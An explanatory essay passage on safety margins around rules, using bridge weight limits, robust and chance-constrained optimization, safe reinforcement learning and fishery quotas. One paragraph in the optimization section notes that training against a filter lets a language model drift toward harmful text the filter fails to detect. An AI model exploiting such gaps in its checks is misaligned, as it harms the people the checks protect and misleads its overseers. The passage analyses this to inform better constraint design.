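# Safety margins around prohibitions: when a buffer protects and when it only moves the edge

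## What a safety margin is and why it might only move the edge

A safety margin is harmless conduct that a rule forbids so that people who go right up to the rule, or slip slightly past it, still do no damage. Engineers, bank regulators, fishery managers, traffic authorities and rabbis all use such margins, and so do the companies that write rules for AI models. The same doubt comes up in all these fields: if people push against any limit, a stricter rule may only change where they push.

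A bridge's weight limit shows the parts of a safety margin. Engineers in Missouri sometimes have to rate an old reinforced-concrete bridge without knowing how much steel is inside it, so they put known weights on it in a proof load test. According to the National Academies' *Methods of Evaluation of Weight Limits for Bridges and Culverts*, a chapter of *State Bridge Load Posting Processes and Practices* (2014), the state then sets the bridge's capacity at 75% of the load it carried in the test. A bridge that held 40 tons gets a rating of 30 tons. If the county posts that rating as the limit, the driver of a 35-ton truck is not allowed to cross, even though the truck would very probably cross without trouble.

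### Four terms on one scale

Suppose also that the police on this road ignore small excesses and ticket only vehicles that weigh 32 tons or more. The bridge then has three lines, and the margin is the distance between two of them.

| Term | Meaning | On the example bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard line | The point at which an action becomes harmful | 40 tons |
| Effective line | The point at which breaking the rule has consequences in practice | 32 tons |
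| Rule line | The point at which an action becomes forbidden | 30 tons |
| Margin, or buffer | The distance between the rule line and the hazard line, deliberately left unused | 10 tons |

A driver with 31 tons breaks the law and nothing happens to him. Drivers who know the habits of the police will treat 32 as the limit, so only eight of the ten tons still serve as a buffer.

A single hazard line at 40 tons is a useful simplification, but it makes the limit look sharper than it is. The test showed that the bridge survived 40 tons once; it might fail at 45 or at 70. Harm can also build up slowly. *Definition of Load Ratings*, from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), defines the inventory rating as the load that can safely use a bridge indefinitely. The operating rating is the maximum permissible load, and unlimited use at that level shortens the bridge's life. The Federal Highway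 Administration (FHWA) describes a county bridge with an inventory rating of 38 tons and an operating rating of 64, for a type of truck whose legal weight is 36. The margin is 2 tons if the concern is wear and 28 if it is collapse. State engineers disagree on which rating to use. Of the 43 states in the National Academies' survey, 22 post weight limits on weak bridges at the operating rating, five at the inventory rating, and the rest somewhere between or by a formula.

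### The relocation objection

A haulier who is paid by the ton will load 40 tons if the limit is 40, and 30 if the county lowers it to 30. At the lower limit he needs more trips, so a 300-ton gravel job that took eight now takes ten. But he has the same incentive as before to add another ton, misread the scale, or argue about what counts as weight. The general claim is that an agent that gains from going further will stop at the limit wherever it is, so a tighter rule moves the pressure to the new limit without reducing it. The problem gets worse if the county treats the large number of trucks at 30 tons as a sign of danger and lowers the limit to 25, because trucks will soon cluster at 25 too.

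Lawyers have long taken this behaviour for granted. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Knox* (1930), the state sued a gasoline distributor for a tax it had hoped to avoid. Justice Holmes thought the company's motive immaterial, because a line in the law means that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can", provided you do not cross it. Software designers see the same behaviour. Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2023) note in *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* that maximising reward under constraints usually takes an agent to the edges of what the constraints allow. Under standard assumptions, the best permitted choice provably lies on any limit the agent would otherwise cross.

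A change in Manitoba law provided something close to a test on real trucks. In June 2011 the province raised the limit for eight-axle double-trailer trucks from 62,500 to 63,500 kg. In *Evolution of Truck Weight Limits and Bridge Live Load Models*, Pushka compared weigh-scale records from before and after the change. Before it, about 2 to 4% of these trucks weighed more than 62,500 kg. Afterwards 8 to 12% did, but no more than about 4% exceeded the new limit. So law-abiding hauliers carried heavier loads when the limit rose, and overloaders seem to have done the same. The objection is about tightening a limit, and this one was loosened, but it is hard to see why hauliers would not adjust to a tighter limit too.

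Roughly nine in ten trucks in the same records still ran below the old limit, and between a fifth and a third of the fleet was empty. Turnpike doubles, another type of truck, got the same extra 1,000 kg a year later, and their weights barely changed. They mostly carry general freight, which fills the trailer before it reaches the weight limit, whereas the eight-axle trucks haul grain and petroleum. (Pushka had few records of turnpike doubles from before the change, so the comparison is loose.) We should therefore expect relocation from those the limit actually stops, and they may be a small part of the traffic.

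### Why pressing may do no harm

If a bridge can bear 40 tons and the posted limit is 30, a haulier who loads to the limit on every trip does no damage, because he is still ten tons below what the bridge can bear. The objection that a margin only moves the edge is about how close he comes to the limit, but the condition of the bridge depends on how much he weighs. As long as the hazard line stays where it was, moving the edge is how the margin works. A lower limit won't make hauliers lose interest in weight, and few engineers can have hoped it would. They expect hauliers to load up to the limit, so they set it at a weight the bridge can safely bear.

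The Manitoba case is consistent with this reply as well as with the objection. Pushka also calculated the reliability index of the girders in three common types of bridge, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a girder's expected condition and failure. The values ranged from 4.65 to 5.04, above what the design code requires. The trucks had become a tonne heavier but were still well below a dangerous weight. Her calculation covers only bridges designed for Manitoba's own model truck, so it does not show that every old bridge in the province is safe.

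The reply holds only while authorities enforce the rule and measure what actually causes the harm, the hazard doesn't move, and nobody trades the margin away or uses it up elsewhere.

Load limits need strict enforcement because a single overweight truck can break a bridge, even when most drivers obey the limit. In *Impact of Posted Load Limits on Highway Bridge Reliability*, Asantey and Bartlett (2005) modelled the heaviest load of the year on spans of 12 and 40 metres. With perfect compliance, a posted limit made the bridge considerably safer. Much of that gain was gone once one in 40 trucks over the limit ignored the sign, and they call the value of posting questionable without strict enforcement. These results come from a model, not a count of failed bridges. Delaware takes the level of enforcement into account, among other factors, when deciding how low to set a bridge's posted limit.

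A safety margin also does not help much if the limit is set on something other than what causes the damage. Total weight is easy to measure, but a short truck strains a bridge more than a long one of the same weight because it concentrates the load on a few metres. The federal weight formula therefore takes account of axles and length. It allows a four-axle truck 80,000 lb if the outer axles are 57 feet apart, but only 54,000 lb if they are 18 feet apart. Even so, in *Legal Truck Loads and AASHTO Legal Loads for Posting*, Sivakumar, Moses and colleagues (2007) identified short trucks with many axles that are legal but overstress bridges. The four model trucks that engineers use to represent this class have four to seven axles and weigh exactly what the formula permits, as one would expect if operators add axles to carry more.

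Rust can also remove a bridge's margin. If it reduces the example bridge's capacity from 40 tons to 28, the posted limit of 30 tons is 2 tons too high. Nearly all the states in the National Academies' survey (41 of 43) send people to measure how much sound material remains. Late re-rating is enough of a concern that timely re-rating and posting was on the agenda when FHWA reviewed state practice with transportation agencies in 2024. Four states use a posting formula that lowers the limit faster than the bridge loses strength, so weaker bridges get wider margins. For a 40-ton truck, a bridge that can bear 32 tons gets a limit of about 28.5 tons, a margin of about 3.5, while a bridge that can bear 26 tons gets a limit of 20, a margin of 6.

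The United States seems to do worst on the last condition, that nobody bargains the margin away. The federal limit on the total weight of a truck on interstate highways is 80,000 lb. On other roads, 32 states use the same limit, 18 allow more, and none allows less. There are also exemptions for milk, logs, garbage, ready-mixed concrete and Christmas trees, and North Dakota has allowed 10% more weight for farm loads during the harvest. These allowances don't always reduce safety, because a state may have stronger bridges, and overweight permits often apply only to routes whose bridges engineers have already checked. FHWA's *Comprehensive Truck Size and Weight Limits Study* estimated the cost of strengthening or replacing the bridges that heavier trucks would make inadequate. A government that pays for this work raises the weight its bridges can safely carry along with the legal limit, but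 a farm exemption comes with no money for stronger bridges.

Margins look like waste to people who do not know what they are for. According to TxDOT's *Load Posting*, a posted weight limit on a Texas bridge means that two trucks of that weight can safely pass on the bridge at the same time, and even the people who recommend the limits often misunderstand this. Someone who does not know this and watches a lone truck cross at well over the limit will conclude that the sign is too cautious, when the spare capacity is there for a second truck. People can also use up a margin without asking anybody, by taking more risks because they feel protected, as some drivers may do once they wear a seat belt.

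### Three purposes of a margin

People defend safety margins for different purposes, and the objection that a margin only moves the edge is much stronger against some of these purposes than others.

The simplest purpose of a margin is to cover uncertainty about the hazard. Missouri takes off a quarter because nobody can see the steel. Such a margin works even if every truck is loaded to the limit, as long as the engineers' error is smaller than the margin. It should shrink as knowledge improves. Many states run a more refined structural analysis of a bridge, hoping to avoid posting a weight limit at all. When the analysis is right, they regain useful capacity without losing any safety.

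A margin also protects against slips in execution, as when a loader misjudges a heap of wet gravel or a load shifts towards the rear axle. According to Pushka, the committee behind the Canadian bridge code allowed for single axles at up to double their legal weight. Even if a thorough test shows to the pound what a bridge can bear, the margin is still necessary because an axle may carry more than intended. The margin's size should depend on how large these errors are.

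The objection that a margin only moves the edge applies when the margin is meant to prevent temptation. People close to a forbidden thing may find it hard to stop, so the rule keeps them at a distance. Whether this works depends on what tempts them. A man who cannot leave a bottle alone once it is on the table is better off if it never enters the house, because the bottle itself tempts him. A haulier with 29 tons aboard and a limit of 30 is tempted by one more pallet on the dock, and he would be just as tempted with 39 tons aboard and a limit of 40. Moving the limit moves his temptation with it. The margin still makes giving in less dangerous, since if he takes the pallet and crosses at 31 tons, he breaks the rule but the bridge is fine. That protection is worth having, but it does not reduce the temptation. It could even backfire if he learns from crossing safely at 31 tons that he need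 not take the sign seriously.

Whether a particular margin protects anyone or only moves the edge is therefore a question of fact, and the facts to look for are much the same in a bank or a fishery as on a bridge:

- Where does the harm begin, and how well does anyone know?
- Where does the rule draw its line, and on what measure?
- At what point does breaking the rule have consequences?
- Who gains from going further, and how many of them does the limit actually stop?
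- What does the margin cost, and who pays?
- Does harm fall once the margin is in place?

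## Robust and chance-constrained optimization

Mathematical optimization is the most favourable setting for the relocation objection, which holds that a margin only moves the edge. An analyst chooses a quantity to maximize (the objective) and sets the conditions that every acceptable answer must meet (the constraints). A computer then searches for the acceptable answer that scores highest on the objective, and it will go right up to a limit whenever that raises the score. If a margin protects anyone even here, then pressing against the new line is not enough to make margins useless.

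Suppose a haulier earns $50 a ton on machine parts, $30 a ton on grain and $10 a ton on gravel. He has 10 tons of parts, 10 tons of grain and as much gravel as he likes. With a limit of 40 tons, his best load is all the parts, all the grain and 20 tons of gravel, which earns $1,000. With a limit of 30 tons, he carries 10 tons less gravel and earns $900. Both loads weigh exactly what the limit permits. A limit that he would exceed if he could is a binding constraint. If his trailer were full at 25 tons, as trailers of general freight often are, a limit of 30 tons would not bind him and would cost him nothing.

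### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

The haulier's behaviour is an instance of a general result, which Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove for reinforcement learning in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The safe version also assigns a cost to some actions and sets a budget that the average total cost may not exceed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The theorem states that if every policy that would be best without the budget exceeds it, then every best policy within the budget has an average total cost equal to it.

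The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the budget is 30, and someone claims that the best permitted policy costs 25 and earns a reward of 50.

1. Take a policy that would be best if there were no budget. By assumption it costs more than 30, say 45. It must also earn more than 50. If it earned only 50, the cautious policy would be just as good, and would itself be an unconstrained best policy within the budget, which the theorem rules out. Say it earns 70.
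2. Toss a weighted coin before each run, and follow the bold policy one time in four and the cautious one the other three. The average cost is ¾ × 25 + ¼ × 45 = 30. The average reward is ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 70 = 55.
3. The mixture stays within the budget and earns more than 50, so the cautious policy was not the best permitted one after all.

By the same argument, any policy that leaves some of the budget unused can be improved by mixing in a share of the bold policy small enough to stay within the budget. The largest such share is the unused budget divided by the difference in cost, here 5/20. The mixture doesn't require a coin toss, because a single policy can produce the same average reward and cost. The proof describes each policy by how much time it spends on each combination of situation and action, with early steps counting for more. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these times,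 and for any mixture of two policies there is a single policy with the same times.

The theorem is about the best policy, which a learning program may never find. A neural network can represent only some policies, and its training can get stuck at one that is better than similar policies but not the best. Fan and colleagues point out that standard training methods often settle well inside the limit, as the two older methods they tried did on a simulated navigation task. Their own method stayed close to the limit and earned the most reward. This is a single task, and they don't claim that the ranking holds elsewhere. But their main measure of success was how close the cost came to the limit. Engineers here are working to bring about relocation, which the objection treats as the failure of a margin.

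They also calculate what unused budget is worth. Training changes a policy in small steps, and at any point there is a direction of change that raises the reward fastest (the reward gradient, *g_r*) and another that raises the cost fastest (*g_c*). If the two directions partly agree, spending a share β of the unused budget earns approximately

extra reward = β × unused budget × (*g_r* · *g_c*) / ‖*g_c*‖²

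The last factor is the reward gained per unit of cost. If this is 2.5 and 4 units of budget are left, using half of them gains about 5 units of reward and leaves 2 units of budget. The approximation is good only when little budget is left. If the two directions don't align at all, moving towards the limit gains no reward, so a policy that stays well inside the limit is not always wasteful.

### What a margin costs

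Economists call the loss from tightening a binding limit by one unit its shadow price. The haulier gives up his least valuable cargo first, so the shadow price rises as his limit tightens. At a limit of 30 tons, the next ton he gives up is gravel, and the shadow price is $10. At 15 tons he has no gravel left, so he gives up grain worth $30 a ton. Below 10 tons he gives up machine parts worth $50 a ton.

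The mixing argument shows why this is the usual pattern. Suppose a policy follows the best policy for a budget of 20 half the time and the best policy for a budget of 40 the other half. This mixture uses 30 on average and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for a budget of 30 must do at least as well. Tightening the budget from 40 to 30 therefore loses no more reward than tightening it from 30 to 20. The pattern can fail when something can't be divided. If the cargo is a single 15-ton machine, a limit of 14 tons excludes all of it, and lowering the limit by a few more tons may lose nothing further.

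A margin therefore usually costs more per unit as it widens. When the county lowers a 40-ton limit, the first 20 tons of the reduction cost the haulier $200, and the next 10 cost $300.

Rising shadow prices also make the relocation objection somewhat stronger than it first appeared. The shadow price is roughly what one more illegal ton would bring in, which is $10 at a limit of 30 tons and $30 at a limit of 15. A tighter limit can therefore increase the pressure to exceed it as well as move that pressure. This doesn't affect a computer that never accepts an answer outside the constraints, but it does matter on a road with few police.

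### Two ways to write a limit when the hazard is uncertain

A limit on average cost is a poor safeguard when a single excess does the damage. Respecting a limit only on average means, very loosely, breaking it half the time. The mixture in the proof averages 30 but has a cost of 45 in a quarter of its runs, so if something breaks at a load of 30, it breaks in those runs. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, make this criticism of earlier methods for controlling chemical plants.

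The standard remedies are robust constraints and chance constraints. A robust constraint has to hold in every case within a stated range, the uncertainty set. A designer who believes that a beam can bear somewhere between 80 and 120 tons plans for 80. A chance constraint has to hold with at least a stated probability, such as 99%, and the designer tolerates failure in the remaining 1%. In symbols, if *x* is the decision, *u* is whatever nobody knows in advance, and *f*(*x*, *u*) is positive when harm occurs:

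- robust constraint: *f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 for every *u* in the uncertainty set
- chance constraint: Prob[*f*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated chance of harm

If the position of the hazard line follows a normal distribution, the chance constraint becomes a simple formula, which fisheries managers also use to set catch limits:

**rule line = mean hazard line − z × standard deviation**

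The number *z* depends only on the chance of harm that people will accept. Suppose a chemical plant's reactor cracks above some level of output that nobody knows exactly. The engineers' best estimate is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the plant's manager always runs the reactor at the limit.

| Accepted chance of harm | z | Rule line | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
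| 50% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 83.6 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 69.1 | 30.9 |

Relocation is complete in every row, yet the chance of a cracked reactor falls from one in two to one in a thousand. The strictest limit reduces output by nearly a third, and the later steps reduce risk less than the early ones. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% risk lowers output by about 7 units and removes four percentage points of risk, while going on to 0.1% lowers output by nearly 8 more and removes less than one point. Better knowledge, if it is available, can reduce the risk with less lost output. If tests cut the standard deviation to 5, the 1% limit rises to 88.4, and the plant regains almost 12 units of output at the same risk.

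The meaning of these percentages depends on why the hazard is uncertain. If the reactor has one fixed but unknown strength, a 0.1% limit is almost certainly safe every day, but if it is dangerous, it is dangerous every day. If the strength varies independently from day to day, the same limit leaves about a 31% chance of at least one crack in a year. A manager who wants a 0.1% chance per year would then need a much lower limit.

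Chance constraints and robust constraints are closely related. A limit of 76.7 accepts a 1% chance of harm, but it is also robustly safe for every hazard line at or above 76.7. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) shows that the same holds when a constraint contains many uncertain numbers. Keeping a fixed number of standard deviations away from the limit is equivalent to requiring safety in every case inside an ellipsoid (an oval region in many dimensions) around the best estimates. If the errors are normal, a margin of 5.24 standard deviations brings the risk below one in a million.

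Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, accept chance constraints only if the uncertainty is really random, its distribution can be identified, and the people affected are content with a guarantee in terms of odds. A call centre meets these conditions because it serves thousands of callers and can promise that only a certain fraction will wait too long. A pension saver may not be content with odds, even if the stock market model is perfect, because he retires only once. The conditions are also doubtful for a planning problem whose data are fixed numbers that somebody measured imperfectly. In such cases Ben-Tal and his colleagues prefer a robust constraint, which needs only a range. People can still dispute the choice of range, but it is explicit.

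### What protection cost in published problems

Margins seem to reduce output a lot in the reactor example because the manager can only gain safety by producing less. Real planning problems often have hundreds of variables, and a planner can adjust some to make up for changes in others. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how much difference this makes on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the decisions. The weights are often measured quantities, such as how much fuel a machine uses, so they are known only approximately.

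One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.387, and a commercial solver's solution makes the sum exactly 23.387. Ben-Tal and colleagues then consider errors of up to 0.1% in the weights that look like measurements (−8.598819, for example). In the worst case, the sum falls short of the required minimum by 450% of that minimum. If the errors are random, the solution violates the constraint half the time, and 18% of the time by more than 150%.

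Such a small error does so much damage because the requirement of 23.387 is the small difference between two much larger numbers. The sum consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and several negative terms that total about −104,935, so an error of 0.1% in the negative terms changes the result by about 105. A manager who checked only how exactly the solution met the constraint would have no reason to suspect this sensitivity.

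PILOT4 was the worst case, but errors of only 0.01% caused the optimal solutions of 13 of the 90 problems to violate some constraint by more than 50%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replaced the fragile solutions with robust ones that protected against errors of 0.1%, and the objective worsened by less than 1% in every problem.

A likely reason is that large problems have many solutions that are almost equally good. The solver chooses among them by differences smaller than the errors in the data, and it may well choose a fragile one. A planner who insists on robustness then only has to accept a similar solution that is very slightly worse. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a framework of thin bars that has to be as rigid as possible under a given load. They set the flexibility of the optimal design under that load at 1.000. If stray forces of up to a tenth of the main load also act on it,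 its flexibility rises above 3,360. The robust design has a flexibility of 1.002 under the main load and at most 1.003 with the stray forces.

Protection sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in performance. The same work includes an antenna designed to pick up as little as possible from unwanted directions. The optimal design lets through 0.018, but with manufacturing errors of 0.1% this rises to between 97 and 536. A robust design stays at about 0.065 with or without the errors. This is more than three times the optimum on paper, but nobody could have built that optimum. A more pessimistic robust design, which assumes that all the errors can be as bad as possible at once, reaches only 0.110.

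*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) measures how much value a planner loses by assuming that every uncertain number takes its worst value. Its method lets the planner choose how many will do so at the same time. In one example, the planner chooses from 200 items to get as much value as possible into a knapsack with a weight limit, when each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its label indicates. Without any protection, the best selection is worth 5,592. Protecting against about 37 of the items being at their worst reduces this to 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is then at most 0.57%. Removing the remaining risk by protecting against all 200 being overweight reduces the value to 5,283, a total loss of 5.5%, and this second reduction is more than twice the first.

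### Very high reliability, and learning inside a limit

Hospitals, power grids and cloud services often need failure rates far below 0.57%. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) ask how fast the cost grows as the tolerated failure rate approaches zero. For example, they ask how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to cut the chance of a serious shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

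The extra capacity needed depends on how common extreme demand is. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, capacity has to rise from 130.9 to 132.9, or about 1.5%. If the chance of demand exceeding a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level, the distributor needs 41% more capacity for the same improvement. Deo and Murthy prove that in a wide class of problems the growth rate depends mainly on how each uncertain quantity behaves separately, and hardly on how the quantities move together. This helps planners, who seldom have enough data on several extremes happening at once.

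Planners who distrust their own probabilities commonly require the constraint to hold for every distribution close enough to the estimated one. Several popular definitions of "close enough" make the cost grow exponentially faster than necessary as the reliability target rises, while others keep the excess to a constant or logarithmic factor. A margin can therefore be far too wide simply because the planner chose a convenient definition.

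In process control, engineers can set the margin by experiment. Petsagkourakis and colleagues tighten each limit by an amount called a backoff, then simulate the plant to look for the smallest backoffs that keep the whole run within the original limits with the desired probability. They tune the backoffs while training the policy, so the margins reflect how closely that policy approaches the limits. The plant breaks its limits too often if the backoffs are too small, but backoffs that are too large hurt performance and may leave no permitted way to run it.

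Simulations help less when a program has to learn in the real world, where every mistake counts. Earlier methods with good guarantees on reward let total violations grow with the square root of the number of attempts. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program can, with high probability, avoid violations altogether if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. While following that policy, the program records how much each action counts toward the limit. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, which shrinks as it gains experience. It then tries only policies that stay within the limit with the allowance included.

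The guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. It also requires a known safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit. The main term of the bound on reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to the gap between the two. If the limit is 30, that term is ten times larger when the safe policy costs 29 than when it costs 20.

When designers know only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. Total violations then stay below a fixed ceiling however long the program runs. But in this total, attempts under the limit offset those over it, which is reasonable for a monthly emissions cap but useless for a bridge.

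### Why a larger search needs a larger margin

The reactor calculation assumed that the plant's limit did not depend on which reactor happened to look strongest in tests. An optimizer compares many options and keeps the one that looks best, which changes what a 5% risk means.

Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe option 5% of the time. Somebody who searches through 100 independent unsafe options will find at least one that passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the test wrongly passes only 0.1% of unsafe options, the figure drops to 9.5%. The test is equally accurate for every option, but the search keeps the unsafe ones that it wrongly passes. If unsafe options also tend to be more profitable, the optimizer will choose one of these over any safe option.

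The margin therefore has to grow with the number of options. Suppose the test measures an option's danger with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 10, and each unsafe option lies exactly on the hazard line. With a margin of 16.4, 5% of the unsafe options pass.

| Unsafe options searched | Chance that at least one passes with a margin of 16.4 | Margin that keeps this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
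| 1 | 5% | 16.4 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 32.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 44.1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 53.2 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of options because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution, but it has to grow much faster if such errors are more common. If the options resemble each other, the test's errors tend to be similar for all of them, and a million options may amount to only a few hundred independent ones. The larger difficulty is that the margin applies to safe options too. If everything useful lies within 50 units of the hazard line, a margin wide enough for a million options rules out all of it.

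A design that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, and an optimizer given only those trials will treat it as perfectly safe. In a transport problem with 1,000 observations, Deo and Murthy found that the usual sampling method fell well short of its target whenever the target failure rate was below 1%. Its solutions never achieved a true failure rate below 0.1%, however strict the target. Deo and Murthy can reach lower failure rates by extrapolating from less extreme cases, but only by assuming something about how the extremes behave.

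Retesting the chosen solution on new data is often less wasteful than widening the margin for every candidate. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, explain why the data must be new. A standard statistical guarantee assumes that the next case is interchangeable with the cases already seen. Once the optimizer has used those cases to choose a solution, that solution fits them better than it will fit the next one, so the guarantee no longer applies. Zhao, Yu and colleagues therefore keep a second dataset out of the search and use it to calculate an upper bound on how far the chosen solution is likely to exceed the limit.

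If the solution fails this check, Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing new data and solving the problem again until a solution passes, or tightening the limit during the search. But repeating until something passes is itself a search. With the 5% test, an unsafe option has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent tests. Retesting every option that passes the first test therefore leaves a 22% chance that at least one of 100 unsafe options passes both. That is far lower than the 99.4% chance with a single test, but still more than four times the 5% limit that the test might seem to ensure.

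### Harms that the constraint leaves out

No margin helps against a harm that the constraint doesn't measure. Suppose a regulator lowers a factory's smoke limit from 100 units a day to 70 to be safe. If the factory can cheaply wash the smoke with water and pour the water into a river, it will meet the new limit by putting 30 units into the river. The air is cleaner and the regulator records a margin of 30 units, but the total pollution is the same. This kind of relocation is more serious than operating right up to a new limit, and a tighter smoke limit makes it worse because it raises the shadow price of smoke, and so the reward for getting rid of it another way. The short trucks with extra axles exploit a similar gap in the federal weight formula.

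In the training method of Fan and colleagues, the optimizer finds such gaps without anyone intending it. Each training step moves the measured cost towards the limit and also changes the model in the direction that raises reward, after removing from that direction whatever would change the measured cost. What remains includes every reward-raising change that the cost measure misses, whether harmless or not, and lowering the limit leaves all of those changes available. Developers who train a language model against a filter have the same problem with any harmful text that the filter does not detect. Similarly, if the factory's regulator lowered the smoke limit to 50 or to 20, the river would only get dirtier until somebody measured its pollution and set a limit for that as well.

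## Catch limits in fisheries

A fishing quota limits how many tonnes of a species boats may take from an area in a year. In the north-east Atlantic, scientists calculate a safety margin with the same kind of formula that was used to set the chemical plant's limit, and publish their numbers. Governments then negotiate the quota. Fisheries are therefore a good case for studying what happens to a carefully calculated margin when people who want to use it up help set the rule.

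### How ICES calculates the margin

The scientists work through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and others. They measure a stock by the total weight of its mature fish. A stock can lose many of these before it produces noticeably fewer young. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines the hazard line, Blim, as the stock size below which there is a high risk that fewer young fish will join the stock. For the northern hake stock, which lives mainly between the Bay of Biscay and the North Sea, ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) puts Blim at 61,563 tonnes of mature females.

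Nobody can count the fish. Scientists estimate the stock from catches and research surveys, so a stock that looks safe may already be below Blim. ICES therefore sets a higher, precautionary level:

**Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × σ)**

Magnusson quotes this definition from ICES's 2017 technical guidelines in the manual for the icesAdvice software package. The hake advice uses the same formula. The σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock, so a σ of 0.2 means a typical error of about 20%. The 1.645 is the *z* that gave a 5% risk for the reactor. The formula uses an exponential because the errors are proportional, so an estimate is as likely to be 1.2 times too high as 1.2 times too low.

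A stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2 has a Bpa of about 139,000 tonnes, because exp(1.645 × 0.2) is about 1.39. If better surveys halved σ, Bpa would drop to about 118,000 tonnes. Hake has a σ of 0.147, so its Bpa is 78,405 tonnes, 27% above its limit.

### What the 5% leaves out

If the estimate is exactly 139,000 tonnes, there is a 5% chance that the true stock is below 100,000 tonnes. A stock slightly below Blim still reproduces, though less reliably, so this is not the chance of a collapse. The 5% applies to each stock separately, so among 20 stocks estimated to be at Bpa, we should expect one to be below its limit.

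Blim is itself uncertain, though the formula treats it as a known number. *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022) reports an analysis of 51 stocks of small open-water fish in which Blim depended on the length of the records, whether the stock was growing or shrinking, and, most of all, the estimation method. If the Blim of 100,000 tonnes is as uncertain as the stock estimate, a stock estimated at 139,000 tonnes has about a 12% chance of being below Blim.

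A limit may also be so far too low that adding 39% to it gives little protection. Albertsen and colleagues compared the limits for 69 stocks with the size each stock would have if nobody fished it. The limits ranged from 1.3% to 38% of that size, and half were below 10%, a level at which New Zealand would consider closing a fishery.

The σ term also measures only random scatter, so it does not account for an assessment that consistently overestimates the stock. If the estimates run 15% too high, the 5% chance becomes about 17%. For hake, new data lowered the earlier estimates of the stock year after year until the 2025 assessment raised them. Satterthwaite, in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, argues that the way scientists select and review assessments can unintentionally introduce bias, and that this bias may be as large as the difference between commonly used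 buffers. Albertsen and colleagues also give 1.4 as the usual ratio of Bpa to Blim, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2. Where that ratio is only a convention, the margin is a poor indication of how well scientists know the particular stock.

Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues (2021), in *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability*, reviewed ICES assessments from 2011 to 2019 and found that scientists had revised the reference points for 64% of the stocks. The revisions often changed a stock's official status, but overall they made stocks look neither better nor worse, which does not support the suspicion that scientists revise these levels to make stocks look healthier.

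### From stock size to tonnes of catch

A law can't forbid a stock to shrink, so the margin has to work through the catch. ICES starts from the rate of fishing that gives the largest catch in the long run. It lowers that rate if fishing at it would leave more than a 5% chance of the stock being below Blim. The advice for the year then depends on the size of the stock:

1. Above a trigger level, which for most stocks is Bpa, ICES advises fishing at the full rate.
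2. Below the trigger, it lowers the rate in proportion. A stock at 80% of the trigger gets 80% of the full rate, so the catch falls to roughly 64% of what it would be at the trigger.
3. If that would still leave the stock below Blim, ICES advises a catch small enough to bring it back above, or no catch at all if none is small enough.

For hake, ICES forecast in 2025 what different catches in 2026 would leave in the sea.

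| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Mature females in 2027 (tonnes) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140,088 | No fishing |
| 54,912 | 104,520 | ICES's advice |
| 96,575 | 78,405 | Stock falls to Bpa |
| 124,324 | 61,563 | Stock falls to Blim |

Boats that take the full advised catch still take about 69,000 tonnes less than the catch that would bring the stock down to its limit. Fishing right up to the quota does no harm here, just as the haulier does no harm by always loading to 30 tons on a 40-ton bridge.

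Fish taken above the quota are missing from the stock the following year, whereas a bridge that has carried a slightly overweight truck is normally as strong the next day. So a margin that easily absorbs one bad year of fishing can disappear after several.

### Who chooses the risk

American law separates the choice of risk from the choice of quota. Richard Methot describes the system in the workshop report by Albertsen and colleagues:

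1. A stock assessment gives the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing the current stock at the highest permitted rate.
2. One of eight regional councils adopts a rule for how far to stay below that limit, given the scientific uncertainty. The council's scientific committee applies the rule and recommends an acceptable biological catch.
3. The council sets the annual catch limit, which may be lower than the acceptable biological catch but not higher.

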